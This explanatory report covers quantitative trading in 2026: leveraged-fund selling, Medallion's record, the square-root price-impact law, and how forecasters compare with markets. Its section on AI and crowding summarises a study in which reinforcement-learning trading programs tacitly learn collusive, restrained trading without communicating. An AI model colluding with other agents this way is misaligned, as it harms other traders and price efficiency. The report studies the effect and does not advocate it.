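Some of the selling in 2026 came from funds whose trades did not depend on which shares were cheap. In South Korea, individual investors had bought funds that promise twice the daily return of one company, such as Samsung Electronics or the chipmaker SK Hynix. Such a fund holds 200 of exposure for every 100 of capital. If the share falls 5%, the fund has 190 of exposure and 90 of capital, and has to sell 10 the same day to bring its exposure back to twice its capital. After a rise, it has to buy. Goldman described the Korean market as a giant self-reinforcing loop. By early July the exchange had halted all trading six times in 2026, half of all such halts since it adopted the rule for them in 2000.

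Volatility-control funds follow a related rule, aiming for a fixed amount of risk. A fund with a target of 10% a year puts all its money in shares when the market's volatility is 10%, and half when it is 20%. Between mid-October and late November, these funds sold about $400 billion of shares, according to Hedgeweek's *Quantitative funds struggle to navigate heightened equity market volatility*. The Nasdaq 100 was moving 3% to 6% a day at the time. Goldman expected trend-following funds to sell another $68 billion within a week.

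Like portfolio insurance in 1987, these rules work for one investor but not when many follow them at once. They are also the purest example of Danielsson and Shin's problem, because the sales raise the volatility that the rule uses to decide how much to sell. After selling, though, the funds have less left to sell, and they buy again when markets calm down.

### Whether AI makes funds more alike

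Shared methods helped cause the losses of 2007, which is a reason to worry about funds that rely on similar AI. Bruno Schneller of the investment firm Erlen Capital said of October 2026 that much of the industry had been "trading the same underlying theme, even when portfolios look very different on paper".

Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji give the idea a theoretical basis in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025). They simulate a market in which several traders have private information about an asset's value, and each uses a reinforcement-learning program to choose the size of its orders. The programs aren't instructed to cooperate and can't communicate, but they learn to trade more cautiously than competitors would, which keeps their profits high and makes prices less informative.

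The programs learn to restrain their trading in two ways. When there is little random trading in the market, a program can tell from the price that a rival has traded too aggressively, and it responds by trading aggressively itself, which makes restraint worthwhile for both. When there is a lot of random trading, a program that happens to lose money on a large order is too quick to stop placing large orders. Because all the programs learn this way, they all end up trading cautiously.

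The second result matters more for crowding because it shows that identical learning methods can produce identical errors without any contact between firms. But the error here makes positions smaller, which would make a forced sale less harmful. The simulation also has no borrowing, so it can't produce a chain of sales like the one in August 2007. The simulation is evidence that AI traders can behave alike, but the idea that this could cause crashes is conjecture.

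The losses of 2026 are not evidence for that step either. The crowded positions were shares of AI companies, which human stock-pickers also owned. The stock-pickers did badly in July, while quantitative funds recovered, and lost 2.9% in the week to October 15. Results also varied widely among computer-driven firms. Quantedge gained 7.2% in October, and even among market-neutral funds the gap between the top and bottom managers was 3.66 points. The programs in the Quantiacs contests had also traded quite differently from one another. The crises of 1998 and 2007 happened without modern AI.

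None of this rules out a problem in the next crisis, because portfolios that differ on ordinary days can still fall together. In July 2007 the portfolios of cheap shares lost money while the momentum portfolios gained, so a fund that held both must have seemed well diversified. On August 8 and 9 the momentum portfolios fell too, and one of them would have lost about 31% over the two days at a leverage of eight. A useful test would measure whether funds that share an AI model trade more alike on days like those than on quiet days. Goldman's published averages group funds by strategy and don't identify the software that chose the trades, so they can't be used for this test.

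## Renaissance Technologies: what the Medallion fund's record shows

The funds that lost money in August 2007 and October 2026 held many of the same positions as their rivals. Renaissance Technologies, a Long Island firm founded by the mathematician James Simons, has tried to avoid such overlap in its main fund, Medallion, by limiting the fund's size and keeping its methods secret. Medallion trades shares, futures and currencies by computer, mostly for the firm's own staff. No other known fund has earned such high returns over so many years.

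### The record from 1988 to 2018

Gregory Zuckerman published the yearly returns in his 2019 book *The Man Who Solved the Market*. Finance professor Bradford Cornell analysed them that December in a paper, *Medallion Fund: The Ultimate Counterexample?* The table follows the summary of Cornell's paper in LeCompte's *Proof of Superior Investment Expertise?*, except for the losing year after fees, which comes from the website Of Dollars And Data.

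| 1988–2018 | Before fees | After fees |
|---|---|---|
| Average yearly return | 66.1% | 39.2% |
| Standard deviation | 31.7% | 20.3% |
| Losing years | none | one (1989, −4%) |

The two columns are consistent for 1989 because Medallion charges 5% of capital a year as well as up to 44% of profits, and the 5% alone would turn a 1% gain into a 4% loss. From 1990 onwards, the fund's lowest yearly return before fees was 31.5%. In 2008 it made 82% after fees while the S&P 500 lost 37%. Cornell estimated that Medallion tended to gain when the share market fell, so exposure to the market can't explain its profits, though 31 yearly returns are too few to measure that tendency precisely.

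Cornell also calculated that $100 invested in 1988 would have grown to $398.7 million before fees, about 200,000 times the $1,910 it would have become in the US share market. No investor earned anything like this, because the firm pays out most of the profits. If an investor had kept $100 in the fund for all 31 years, taken the average 39.2% in cash each year and put the cash into US shares, which returned about 10% a year, they would have ended with roughly $7,200. That is nearly four times the market's $1,910.

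### How far outsiders can check it

Renaissance does not publish Medallion's returns, and the fund's audited accounts go only to investors. Renaissance Technologies' *Form ADV* (2020), a brochure that US investment advisers must file with the Securities and Exchange Commission, shows that the firm does much of the bookkeeping itself. It values the investments, generally from public prices, administers the Medallion funds organised in Bermuda, including their accounting, and produces Medallion's monthly statements. The Bank of New York Mellon prepares the statements for most of the funds Renaissance sells to outsiders.

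Medallion is still very unlikely to have invented its profits. Registered accountants audit the funds every year, the custodians that hold their assets report daily, and Medallion mostly trades assets with public prices. Zuckerman told Institutional Investor that the commission's staff spent two years in the firm's offices after Bernard Madoff's fraud was exposed. According to the brochure, the US tax authority was also auditing some of Medallion's past trades and might demand more tax from its investors. Madoff paid old clients with new clients' money, but Medallion stopped taking new money from outsiders in 1993 and cashed out those who remained in the mid-2000s.

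BloombergQuint's *How Renaissance's Medallion Fund Became Finance's Blackest Box* puts the fund's profit at about $55 billion over 28 years. According to Whyte (2020), in *Famed Medallion Fund “Stretches . . . Explanation to the Limit,” Professor Claims*, the fund managed about $10 billion from 2010 to 2018 and returned more than 29% after fees each year. That implies a profit of roughly $20 billion or more for 2010 to 2016 alone, which is consistent with Bloomberg's total. The two figures may share some sources, so their agreement is only weak evidence that they are right.

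The fund's size and borrowing are harder to establish. Rekenthaler's *Medallion Fund Is Like No Other* (2017) gave its capital as $3.5 billion. Docoh's *Renaissance Technologies LLC*, compiled from regulatory filings, lists $48.2 billion for the entity Medallion Holdings, but such filings count assets before subtracting debts. Outsiders cannot work out Medallion's leverage from these numbers.

### What is known of the method

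The brochure describes four kinds of model. Forecast models predict returns, cost models predict what the trades will cost, risk models help limit losses, and beta models estimate exposure to the market. All use publicly available financial data. People rarely override the computer, but they may do so when they think the risk is much higher than the models indicate.

According to Zuckerman, Medallion holds thousands of long and short positions at once, for anything from moments to a week or two. Its researchers put all their signals into a single trading model instead of running a separate strategy for each. One advantage is lower trading costs. Suppose one signal predicts that a share will rise 0.10% and another that it will fall 0.08%. With separate strategies, one would buy the share, the other would sell it, and the fund would pay for both trades. A single model forecasts a rise of 0.02%,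 which is too little to cover the cost of trading, so the fund doesn't trade.

Clean data matter a great deal when patterns are this faint, because one wrong price can look like a large, profitable move. A former employee quoted in Sileret's *Renaissance Technologies* recalled that seven people with doctorates did nothing but clean data and organise databases, and warned that "the data you can buy will be full of trash". Rivals told Fin24 (2016) that Renaissance also had more data, more signals and better models for deciding how much money to bet on each signal.

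Zuckerman thinks people overlook the fund's "ample and cheap leverage". Lenders offer it because the returns are so steady. If the fund held positions worth ten times its capital (an assumption), a 66% annual return would require the positions to gain only 6.6% a year, or 0.026% per trading day, plus enough to cover the interest. But a 5% fall in the positions would lose half the capital, so this much leverage is safe only if such falls are extremely rare.

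Few employees leave Renaissance, and their right to invest in Medallion is a strong reason to stay. When the firm fired David Magerman and he sued, it settled by granting him access to the fund, according to the CFA Institute's review of Zuckerman's book. Campbell Harvey, a finance professor at Duke University quoted by Whyte, thinks the firm's old ideas have lasted because its staff stay and keep them secret. By comparison, predictors that were published lost more than half of their return afterwards.

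### Being right 50.75% of the time

Robert Mercer, a former co-chief executive, reportedly told a friend that Medallion was right on 50.75% of its millions of trades. The figure is hearsay, but it illustrates the law of large numbers, which holds that as the number of independent bets grows, the share that wins approaches the true probability of winning.

If each bet wins or loses one unit, the average gain is 0.5075 − 0.4925 = 0.015, and the standard deviation is almost exactly 1. After N independent bets, the ratio of the expected total gain to its standard deviation is 0.015√N. After 100 bets, the trader still has a 44% chance of being behind. After 10,000 bets, the chance is about 7%. After a million, the expected gain is 15 standard deviations above zero, and a loss is practically impossible.

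The argument fails if the bets tend to win and lose together. If every pair of bets has a correlation of ρ, then N bets reduce risk only as well as

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. However large N becomes, this number never exceeds 1/ρ. The table gives the yearly Sharpe ratio for a trader who wins 50.75% of the time, makes equal bets that last one day, and has independent results from one day to the next.

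| Bets per day | No correlation | Correlation of 0.001 | Correlation of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.4 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 7.5 | 5.3 | 2.3 |
| 10,000 | 23.8 | 7.2 | 2.4 |
| 100,000 | 75.3 | 7.5 | 2.4 |

A witness from the Tax Policy Center told a US Senate subcommittee that Renaissance's hedge funds made more than 100,000 trades a day. Medallion's yearly returns before fees imply a Sharpe ratio of about 2, not the 75 that would follow if every trade were an independent bet. The yearly figures make the fund look riskier than it is, since much of their variation is between good years and extraordinary ones, but the fund must still have had far fewer independent bets than trades. Many trades are pieces of one larger order, and even a correlation of 0.01 between bets, too small to notice in any single pair, would mean that the last 99,000 of 100,000 daily bets did almost nothing to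 reduce risk.

This is why a risk model matters as much as a forecast, and why adding a weak signal unrelated to the others can help more than improving one already in use. It is also why a portfolio that seems safe can fail. If the correlation between bets rose from 0.001 to 0.01 in a crisis, a trader making 10,000 bets a day would face three times the expected daily risk.

A trader who makes many short-term bets also learns quickly whether a model works. A strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 2.4 reaches a t-statistic of 2 in about eight months on average, while one with a ratio of 0.5 needs 16 years. Like others, Renaissance searched past data for patterns and risked keeping some that had arisen by chance, but it could drop a false signal long before an investor in a slow strategy would have noticed one.

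### Price impact and the best size for an order

A small edge also limits how much money a trader can use, because larger orders move prices further. Traders estimate this price impact with the square-root law:

price movement = c × σ × √(Q/V).

Q is the size of the whole order (which traders usually split into many small ones), V is the total volume traded in a day, σ is the asset's daily volatility, and c is a constant near 1. An order four times as large moves the price only twice as far.

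The law gives the price movement by the end of the order. The early pieces trade at better prices, so if the price follows the same square-root path along the way, the average cost is about two-thirds of the final movement. A round figure for the average cost is σ√(Q/V).

Suppose a model predicts a 0.10% rise in a share that has a volatility of 2% a day and a trading volume of $500 million a day. Leaving out other costs and the price impact of selling, the profit depends on order size as follows.

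| Order as a share of daily volume | Order | Average impact cost | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | $250,000 | 0.045% | $138 |
| 0.11% | $556,000 | 0.067% | $185 |
| 0.20% | $1,000,000 | 0.089% | $106 |
| 0.25% | $1,250,000 | 0.100% | $0 |
| 0.50% | $2,500,000 | 0.141% | −$1,036 |

Profit peaks when the order is about 0.11% of daily volume and falls to zero at 0.25%. In general, for a predicted gain g, the most profitable order is (2g/(3σ))² of daily volume, and at that size impact always takes two-thirds of the gain.

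The profit at the best size is proportional to g³/σ², so a signal that loses half its strength loses seven-eighths of its profit. A little crowding is therefore very costly even to a fund that adjusts its orders perfectly. Halving the cost of trading makes both the best order and the profit four times as large. Harvey supposes that Medallion's trading costs must be exceptionally low, though he says he does not know.

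The law also explains the cap on the fund's size. A trader who doubles every order from its most profitable size loses about two-thirds of the profit. If Medallion had started 2010 with $10 billion and kept every gain, returns of 29% a year would have brought it to about $99 billion by the end of 2018, but it could not have earned 29% at that size without many more signals or much larger markets.

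### Evidence for the square-root law

The best evidence comes from Japan. Sato and Kanazawa (2024), in *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, used records of every trading account on the Tokyo Stock Exchange from 2012 to 2019. Earlier researchers mostly had the orders of a single fund, which might be unusual. Sato and Kanazawa treated consecutive market orders in the same direction by the same trader as parts of one large order, and measured how far the price moved. They fitted the exponent δ in

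price movement ∝ Q^δ

separately for 2,299 stocks, counting a stock twice if it traded both before and after the exchange changed its system in 2015. The average was 0.489, with a standard deviation of 0.071. To find out whether stocks truly differed, they simulated prices that obeyed the law exactly. The simulation also gave an average of 0.489, with a spread of 0.062, so nearly all the variation came from limited data. The average for 1,293 individual traders was 0.493.

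These results are evidence against two well-known theories in which the exponent depends on how the sizes of large orders vary in each stock. This variation differed between stocks, but the differences were unrelated to the exponent.

The constant c is less certain than the exponent, and it matters more to a fund that knows the law. Sato and Kanazawa found an average of 0.84 across stocks and 1.50 across traders. The larger figure corresponds to the round cost used above. At 0.84, the best order in the example would be 0.35% of daily volume instead of 0.11%. *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact* (Vasaikar, 2026) covers 178 days of trading in Apple's shares and reports that a square root fitted much better than a straight line. The constant was 0.69, or 0.34 after a correction for bias. Vasaikar had no account records and had to guess which trades belonged together.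 *Generating realistic metaorders from public data* (2025) has the same limitation and reports a constant of about 0.5 for European share futures.

Researchers disagree more about the cause. In the economist Albert Kyle's influential model, prices move because an order may come from someone with information, and the movement is permanent and proportional to the order's size. *The Subtle Interplay between Square-root Impact, Order Imbalance & Volatility* (2025) notes that this prediction does not fit the data and that no explanation is generally accepted.

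*The "double" square-root law* (2025) offers a mechanical explanation, also from Tokyo data. The impact of each small order grows with the square root of its size and then fades with the square root of time. Suppose equal orders arrive one per minute. After n minutes the remaining effects add up to 1 + 1/√2 + 1/√3 + … + 1/√n, which is roughly 2√n, so four times as many orders move the price about twice as far. If this is right, even trades made with no information move the price and cost the trader money.

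Bonart has proposed a simpler derivation of the square-root impact law, in which the square root comes from the random wandering of prices, because a random walk of n steps typically ends about √n steps from where it began. *On Bonart's interpretation of the Square-Root Impact Law* (October 2026) objects that although a random walk's typical distance from its start grows, its average movement is zero, whereas buying pushes prices up on average. It backs this with a solvable model in which typical distance and average movement behave completely differently. The objection is convincing, but it applies to the explanation, not the measurements.

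The square-root relationship may also not hold for very small orders. *Diffusive in plain sight* (2026) derives an impact proportional to the trading rate when the rate is low, and a square-root impact at higher rates. The European futures data may show a similar pattern, but only for orders below 0.0005% of daily volume, far smaller than the best order in the example.

Past prices do not reflect a trading firm's own future orders, but because the law is regular, the firm can estimate beforehand how much those orders will cost, and so estimate part of its deployment error. The estimate leaves out rivals who trade on the same signal, and it assumes normal conditions. In August 2007, the same amount of trading moved prices much further than it had a month before.

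### The funds for outside investors

Renaissance also runs funds that are open to outside investors. Before 2020, these funds together held several times as much money as Medallion. The Renaissance Institutional Equities Fund (RIEF) holds US-listed shares and aims to beat the S&P 500 with less than half of the index's market exposure. The Renaissance Institutional Diversified Alpha fund (RIDA) trades shares and futures worldwide. Both hold their positions for much longer than Medallion does.

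The results have been ordinary. In 2018, when Medallion gained 76%, RIEF made 8.5% and RIDA 3.2%. In 2020 RIDA lost 31.6%. Renaissance admitted in its brochure dated March 30 of that year that the beta models for these funds "have not performed as expected" in the recent turmoil. RIDA and a sister fund together managed $29.3 billion before 2020. By late 2024 they had merged and had $3.6 billion left, according to Institutional Investor. RIEF shrank from nearly $36 billion to just under $20 billion.

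| Period | RIEF | RIDA |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | +22.7% | +15.6% |
| October 2025 | −14.4% | −15.6% |
| October 2026 | +6.0% | +4.6% |
| January to October 2026 | +12.3% | +22.4% |

InvestmentNews, the source of the October 2025 figures, reports that most systematic funds ended that month flat. RIEF then gained 12.65% in November (Taub, 2025, *Renaissance's Public Funds Stage Double-Digit Comeback in November*) but remained about 3.6% below its September level.

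RIEF, not Medallion, gained 6% in October 2026 while many rivals lost money. Hedgeweek's *Renaissance Technologies gains 6% in October as hedge fund peers suffer losses* gives no figure for Medallion. The S&P 500 fell slightly that month, so RIEF's gain did not come from a rising market. But one month is weak evidence of skill, and RIEF had lost more than twice as much a year earlier.

The square-root law suggests why the same firm did so much worse with more money. For a fund's best order to be 5% of a day's volume in a share with a volatility of 2%, the predicted gain must be about 0.67%, nearly seven times the gain in the earlier example. Gains that large usually take weeks, so the fund can make fewer independent bets. With the same accuracy and number of positions, a fund that replaces its bets monthly has a Sharpe ratio less than a quarter of that of a fund that replaces them daily.

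A less flattering explanation for the gap is that Medallion, which holds the employees' own money, might profit at the outside funds' expense. Renaissance acknowledges in its brochure that one fund's trading inevitably affects another's. It runs the models on separate machines, decides at random which order goes first when two funds want the same trade, and periodically checks that Medallion is not materially harming the others. Zuckerman told Institutional Investor that he had never seen evidence of anything nefarious. The difference in holding periods explains the gap well enough without assuming that Medallion profits at the other funds' expense.

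### One survivor among many funds

Luck does not explain Medallion's record. Its average return before fees is about 11 standard errors above the return on Treasury bills. By the formula for the best of many worthless trading rules, the best of a million worthless funds would average about 4.9. Some funds also earn steady profits for years by selling protection against crashes, then lose everything when one comes, but Medallion made some of its largest gains in 2008.

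The record's implications for markets are more open to dispute. Cornell concluded that no adequate rational explanation exists for the fund's returns. Calvello (2020), in *The Medallion Fund, Skepticism, and a Failure to Comprehend*, objected that this conclusion reflects Cornell's thinking more than the fund. A consultant who spoke to Whyte argued that Cornell had made the wrong comparison, because Medallion resembles a trading firm such as Hudson River Trading. Such a firm is a technology business that needs little capital, so its profits look enormous as a percentage of that capital. This argument is persuasive. If Medallion earned 66% on $10 billion and made 100,000 trades a day, its profit was about $260 per trade. Such profits may be the reward that Grossman and Stiglitz expected for research so expensive that few rivals can match it.

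Medallion's record is poor evidence about quantitative trading in general, because people study the fund for its success. Andrew Lo told Bloomberg in about 2007 that "all the quants in the world" were trying to follow Simons. Yet the average quantitative fund made 7.7% in 2025, less than the average hedge fund or the S&P 500, according to Briefly's *Renaissance, Schonfeld, and Engineers Gate stung in a shaky start for quants*. Rekenthaler called Simons's results "one item of evidence" and pointed out that even Renaissance had not repeated them in its other funds.

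Averages for groups of funds can also be too high, because funds that fail stop reporting. Suppose 1,000 funds earn 5% on average in a year, with a standard deviation of 10%, and the worst fifth close and disappear from the database. The remaining 800 will average about 8.5%.

Medallion did poorly enough in its first two years that it could easily have been among the funds that disappeared. It made 9% after fees in 1988 and lost 4% in 1989, while the S&P 500 rose by about half over the two years. The firm bought out James Ax, who had launched the fund with Simons. The mathematician Elwyn Berlekamp rebuilt the trading system, and the fund made 55% in 1990.

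## Traders and markets compared with public forecasters

Outsiders know the Medallion fund's returns but not its forecasts. Central banks, economists and superforecasters (people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments) publish their forecasts but seldom bet on them. Outsiders therefore have to judge traders mostly by profit and public forecasters mostly by accuracy. Someone can do well on one measure and badly on the other, so the best evidence comes from the few cases where both groups answered the same questions.

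### Accuracy and profit

Forecasters usually judge published probabilities by the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Scores from different sources may not be comparable, because some organisations add the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles the score. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* uses the doubled scale, so someone who is 80% confident and right 80% of the time scores 0.32 instead of 0.16.

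Suppose an event has a 95% chance of happening, and a contract that pays $1 if it happens costs $0.95. A forecaster who says 95% will have an excellent Brier score, about 0.05 on average, but can't make money on the contract because the price already matches the forecast. Now suppose another event has a 53% chance, and its contract costs $0.50. A forecaster who says 53% will average a Brier score of 0.249, barely better than the 0.25 from always saying 50%, but will make an average of 3 cents per contract. Medallion's reported success rate of 50.75% would give a Brier score of 0.2499.

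The two measures are connected. Let p be the forecaster's probability and q the price, and suppose the forecaster buys p − q contracts on each question, or sells if the difference is negative. The average profit per question is then

½ × (Brier score of the price − Brier score of the forecaster) + ½ × average of (p − q)².

A forecaster who repeats the market price earns nothing by trading. Before fees and price impact, a forecaster who is more accurate than the price makes money, and so does one who is equally accurate but disagrees with it. For example, if both have a Brier score of 0.20 and the forecast is always ten percentage points away from the price, the forecaster earns 5 cents per contract on average. A trader can even be profitable with a slightly worse Brier score than the market's.

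Nobody outside a trading firm knows its probability estimates, so most comparisons use the market price, which combines the forecasts of many traders. The price measures those forecasts imperfectly because some traders pay extra to insure against a bad outcome.

### Interest rates: futures, the Fed and superforecasters

Central banks announce interest rates on fixed dates and choose among a few options, so their decisions are convenient for comparing forecasts. Traders bet on US decisions mainly through federal funds futures, whose payoff depends on the average overnight interest rate in a given month. The price implies an expected rate but not the probability of each decision. For example, an expected cut of 0.19 percentage points could mean a 75% chance of a quarter-point cut and a 25% chance of none, or a 55% chance of a quarter-point cut, a 10% chance of a half-point cut and a 35% chance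 of none.

The Federal Reserve's policymakers also publish projections. Steil and Schuster (2026), in *Why the Fed’s Published Inflation Forecasts Are Meaningless*, argue that these have consistently predicted inflation less accurately than private forecasters have. The policymakers' median projections for two and three years ahead are almost always 2%, the Fed's target, so they express an intention more than a forecast. Steil also argues that publishing interest rate forecasts gives officials a reason to vote for the rates they predicted, even after new data have discredited the prediction, which would make the forecasts more accurate but the policy worse. Kevin Warsh, who became chair in 2026, has moved away from such guidance. Hoffman (2026), in *The Fed’s forecasts keep missing, so it may stop making them*, thinks Warsh is probably right that the chart of officials' rate forecasts is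 more trouble than it is worth.

The Fed's staff economists make separate forecasts, which the Fed releases only after about five years, so outsiders can't compare recent ones with futures. In 2000 the economists Christina and David Romer found that the staff's older inflation forecasts were better than commercial ones.

Superforecasters have predicted the Fed's decisions more accurately than futures prices have. The term comes from research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who collected 28,000 predictions from 284 experts and found that the average expert was only slightly more accurate than random guessing. Tetlock then co-founded the Good Judgment Project, which gathered forecasts from large numbers of volunteers and won a tournament run by a US intelligence agency. A company called Good Judgment now sells forecasts by the best of those volunteers.

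The Financial Times journalist Joel Suss found the superforecasters 30% more accurate than futures on average in 2024 and 2025, according to Good Judgment's *Superforecasters continue to beat the market*. They had also been more accurate in 2023, and Suss wrote that the advantage was "looking less fluky as time goes on". In December 2025, Good Judgment's *Superforecasting the Fed* (2025) projected that they would be about twice as accurate as futures for the year if the Fed cut rates that week, which it did. The company attributes this to steadier forecasts, since futures prices had moved much more before the decision.

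The company has also compared its forecasters with Polymarket, a large prediction market. Karvetski's *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim* covers 25 meetings of the US, European, British and Japanese central banks. Karvetski scored the probabilities each gave to a rise, a cut and no change in interest rates, on every day before a meeting when both had a forecast. Superforecasters scored better on 76% of the 1,756 days. Averaged by meeting, the Brier scores were 0.102 for Superforecasters and 0.126 for Polymarket.

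This is good evidence that the superforecasters did better, but weaker than the number of days suggests. Someone who is right about a meeting is usually right for weeks, so the sample is closer to 25 than to 1,756, and the same inflation news affected all four central banks. Karvetski works for Good Judgment and reports no test of statistical significance. If the advantage is real, the formula above implies that a superforecaster could have made money on Polymarket before fees. Profit in futures is less certain because banks use them to hedge, and part of any gap between price and forecast may be a payment for taking on their risk.

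### Kalshi's economic markets

Kalshi, a federally regulated US exchange for betting on events, opened in 2021 and lists contracts on inflation, unemployment and interest rates. *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets* (Diercks, Katz and Wright, 2026), a Federal Reserve working paper, compares Kalshi's prices with established forecasts. A typical contract pays $1 if a figure exceeds some threshold, so the difference between the prices at two neighbouring thresholds gives the probability that the figure will fall between them. In July 2025, for example, a bet that the Fed's rate would be above 4% after the December meeting cost 40 cents, and a bet on more than 4.25% cost 22 cents, which implied an 18% chance of a rate between the two.

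The table gives the average error since 2022, in percentage points, on the day of the announcement. The benchmark is the consensus of economists that Bloomberg collects shortly before each release, except for the Fed's rate, where it is the price of futures.

| Forecast | Benchmark | Kalshi (mean) | Kalshi (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation | 0.081 | 0.069 | 0.063 |
| Inflation without food and energy | 0.070 | 0.070 | 0.080 |
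| Unemployment | 0.109 | 0.117 | 0.107 |
| Fed's interest rate | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.000 |

Kalshi's perfect record on interest rates depends on one meeting, in September 2024, when its prices favoured the half-point cut that the Fed made, while many traders expected a quarter point. But the comparison gives Kalshi's median an advantage, because a median has to be one of the possible rates and so is either exactly right or wrong by at least a quarter point. A mean has a small error whenever some doubt remains, even if the most likely outcome happens. Futures give only a mean, and Kalshi's mean had the same average error as the futures.

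The advantage in forecasting inflation is also uncertain. Diercks and colleagues made 18 comparisons, testing three versions of Kalshi's forecast against Bloomberg's consensus of economists on three statistics, with two measures of error. Kalshi was significantly better in three of them, two only at the 10% level, and never significantly worse. Luck alone would produce about two significant results at that level. Kalshi's traders can also read the consensus before they bet, so they should at least match it.

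At longer horizons the differences were small. About 150 days before a Fed meeting, Kalshi's average error was very similar to that of the New York Fed's survey of professional forecasters. But the survey comes out every six weeks, while Kalshi's prices change within minutes of important news.

Diercks and colleagues also tested whether outcomes occurred as often as the prices implied. They mostly did, but low inflation and low unemployment occurred slightly more often than the prices implied. One explanation is that traders paid extra for contracts that would pay out in bad times. In that case, the sellers profited from bearing risk and did not need to forecast better than anyone else.

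### Elections and other events

Whether markets predict elections better than opinion polls depends on how one interprets the polls. In 2008 the economist Joyce Berg and colleagues compared 964 polls from US presidential elections since 1988 with prices on the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small academic exchange. The market was closer to the final vote 74% of the time. The political scientists Robert Erikson and Christopher Wlezien replied that a poll measures opinion on the day, and that early leads usually shrink before the election. Once they adjusted for this, the polls predicted the vote better than the market did.

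Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compares forecasts of 16 US Senate races in November 2026. It reports Brier scores from the day before the election of 0.086 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for Polymarket. These figures assume a Democratic win in Alaska, which was still undecided, and the gap would be wider if the Republican won.

The superforecasters and Polymarket favoured different candidates only in Iowa, where the superforecasters gave the Democrat a 52% chance and Polymarket 43%, and the Democrat won. The superforecasters were also more confident in the Democrats who won Ohio, Michigan and Kansas. Results in different states tend to move together, so one correct judgement about the national mood could explain most of the difference.

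Across a much wider range of questions, public forecasts are fairly reliable. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions on four forecasting platforms. Events generally happened about as often as the forecasts implied, but there were systematic errors in some highly consequential areas. An earlier experiment by the Good Judgment Project suggests that trading adds little accuracy by itself. It found no significant difference in accuracy between a market in which only superforecasters traded and a statistical average of forecasts people gave in surveys.

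All these tests cover only questions that somebody thought to ask. *Scoring a decade of Wall Street and political-risk forecasts* (Mouynes, 2026) graded 135 year-ahead outlooks published over a decade and found that only 16% named the event that went on to move markets. Investors who relied on the others could have lost money even if every prediction in them had come true.

### The M6 competition

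The M6 competition, which ran from March 2022 to February 2023, required each team to submit both forecasts and a portfolio for the same 100 assets and the same period (Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues, *The M6 forecasting competition*, 2023). The assets were 50 large US companies and 50 exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares, bonds or commodities. Teams could submit new forecasts and positions every four weeks, twelve times in all. The organisers offered $300,000 in prizes for the best forecasts, the best portfolios and the best combination of the two.

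For each asset, a team stated the probability that its return would fall in the lowest fifth of the 100, the second fifth and so on up to the highest. The organisers scored these with the ranked probability score, which resembles the Brier score but penalises a forecast more if it is further from the right fifth. For each asset it is

(1/5) × the sum, over the five groups, of (actual cumulative total − forecast cumulative total)².

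The actual running total is 0 for each group before the one the asset landed in, and 1 from that group on. A team that gave every group a 20% probability would score 0.24 for an asset in the lowest or highest fifth, 0.12 for one in the second or fourth, and 0.08 for one in the middle. The average across the five groups is 0.16, which is the benchmark for forecasts.

Teams could take short positions and had to invest between 25% and 100% of their imaginary capital. Each team's score was a variant of the Sharpe ratio that ignored the risk-free rate. The benchmark was an equal investment in all 100 assets.

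Of the 163 teams that took part from the start, 38 (23%) beat the forecasting benchmark, 47 (29%) beat the portfolio benchmark, and 11 (7%) beat both. If the two skills were unrelated, 23% of 29% of the teams would be expected to beat both, which is also 11. The correlation between the two scores was 0.04 among the 138 teams that did not copy the forecasting benchmark. Three teams beat the forecasting benchmark in all twelve periods, but no team beat the portfolio benchmark in all twelve.

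One reason for the weak link is that a forecast can score well without telling anyone what to buy. Filip Staněk, who won the combined prize, came fourth for forecasts and sixth for portfolios. In *Designing Time-Series Models With Hypernetworks & Adversarial Portfolios*, Staněk (2024) explains that the forecasts did well only because they predicted which assets would be volatile. Suppose an asset has a 30% chance of landing in the highest fifth, a 30% chance of landing in the lowest, and about a 13% chance of landing in each of the others. A team that knows this will score about 2.4% better than the benchmark on that asset, on average, but the forecast gives it no reason to buy the asset or sell it short. None of the 11 teams that won on both measures improved on the benchmark's forecasts by more than 2.2%.

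Staněk could not turn the forecasts into a good portfolio, so he used the leaderboard instead. A team that is behind should bet differently from the leaders, because it gains little by copying them, while a team that is ahead should stay close to its rivals. Staněk adjusted the share of short positions based on this reasoning, which raised the chance of a high rank although the expected return was negative. *Benchmarking M6 Competitors* (2024) also notes that the prizes rewarded extreme results. Most competitors whose performance differed significantly from standard benchmarks did worse than the benchmarks.

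Luck was another reason. *M6 Investment Challenge* (Staněk, 2024) tested whether the portfolio scores varied more than they would if every team had the same true Sharpe ratio, and found that they did not (p = 0.926). In simulations where teams chose positions at random, the top 1% did about as well as the real top 1%.

Many teams also lost interest. Only 26 submitted something new in every period, and 39 submitted only once. The old forecasts and portfolios stayed in the rankings, which probably weakened any relationship between forecasting and investment performance.

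Makridakis and colleagues then measured how closely each set of forecasts matched the direction of later returns and sorted the entries into fifths by that correlation. They used their own risk model to rebuild the portfolios from the forecasts. The table gives the median return per unit of risk.

| Correlation of forecasts with returns | Team's own portfolio | Portfolio rebuilt from the forecasts |
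|---|---|---|
| −0.24 | −1.4 | −3.2 |
| −0.08 | −0.8 | −1.4 |
| 0.00 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.08 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| 0.22 | 2.5 | 3.3 |

Teams that were right about direction made money, and would have made more with better control of risk. The typical submission carried more than ten times the risk of the rebuilt portfolio. But the researchers could sort the entries only after the returns were known, and a team with bad forecasts was better off ignoring its forecasts.

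The average of all the teams' forecasts beat the benchmark, although most individual teams did not. The average of their portfolios beat it only after the organisers removed roughly the worst fifth of teams.

M6 is the fairest comparison of forecasting with investing, but it lasted one year and used imaginary money. Participants could not borrow, and their orders did not move prices.

### AI forecasters in late 2026

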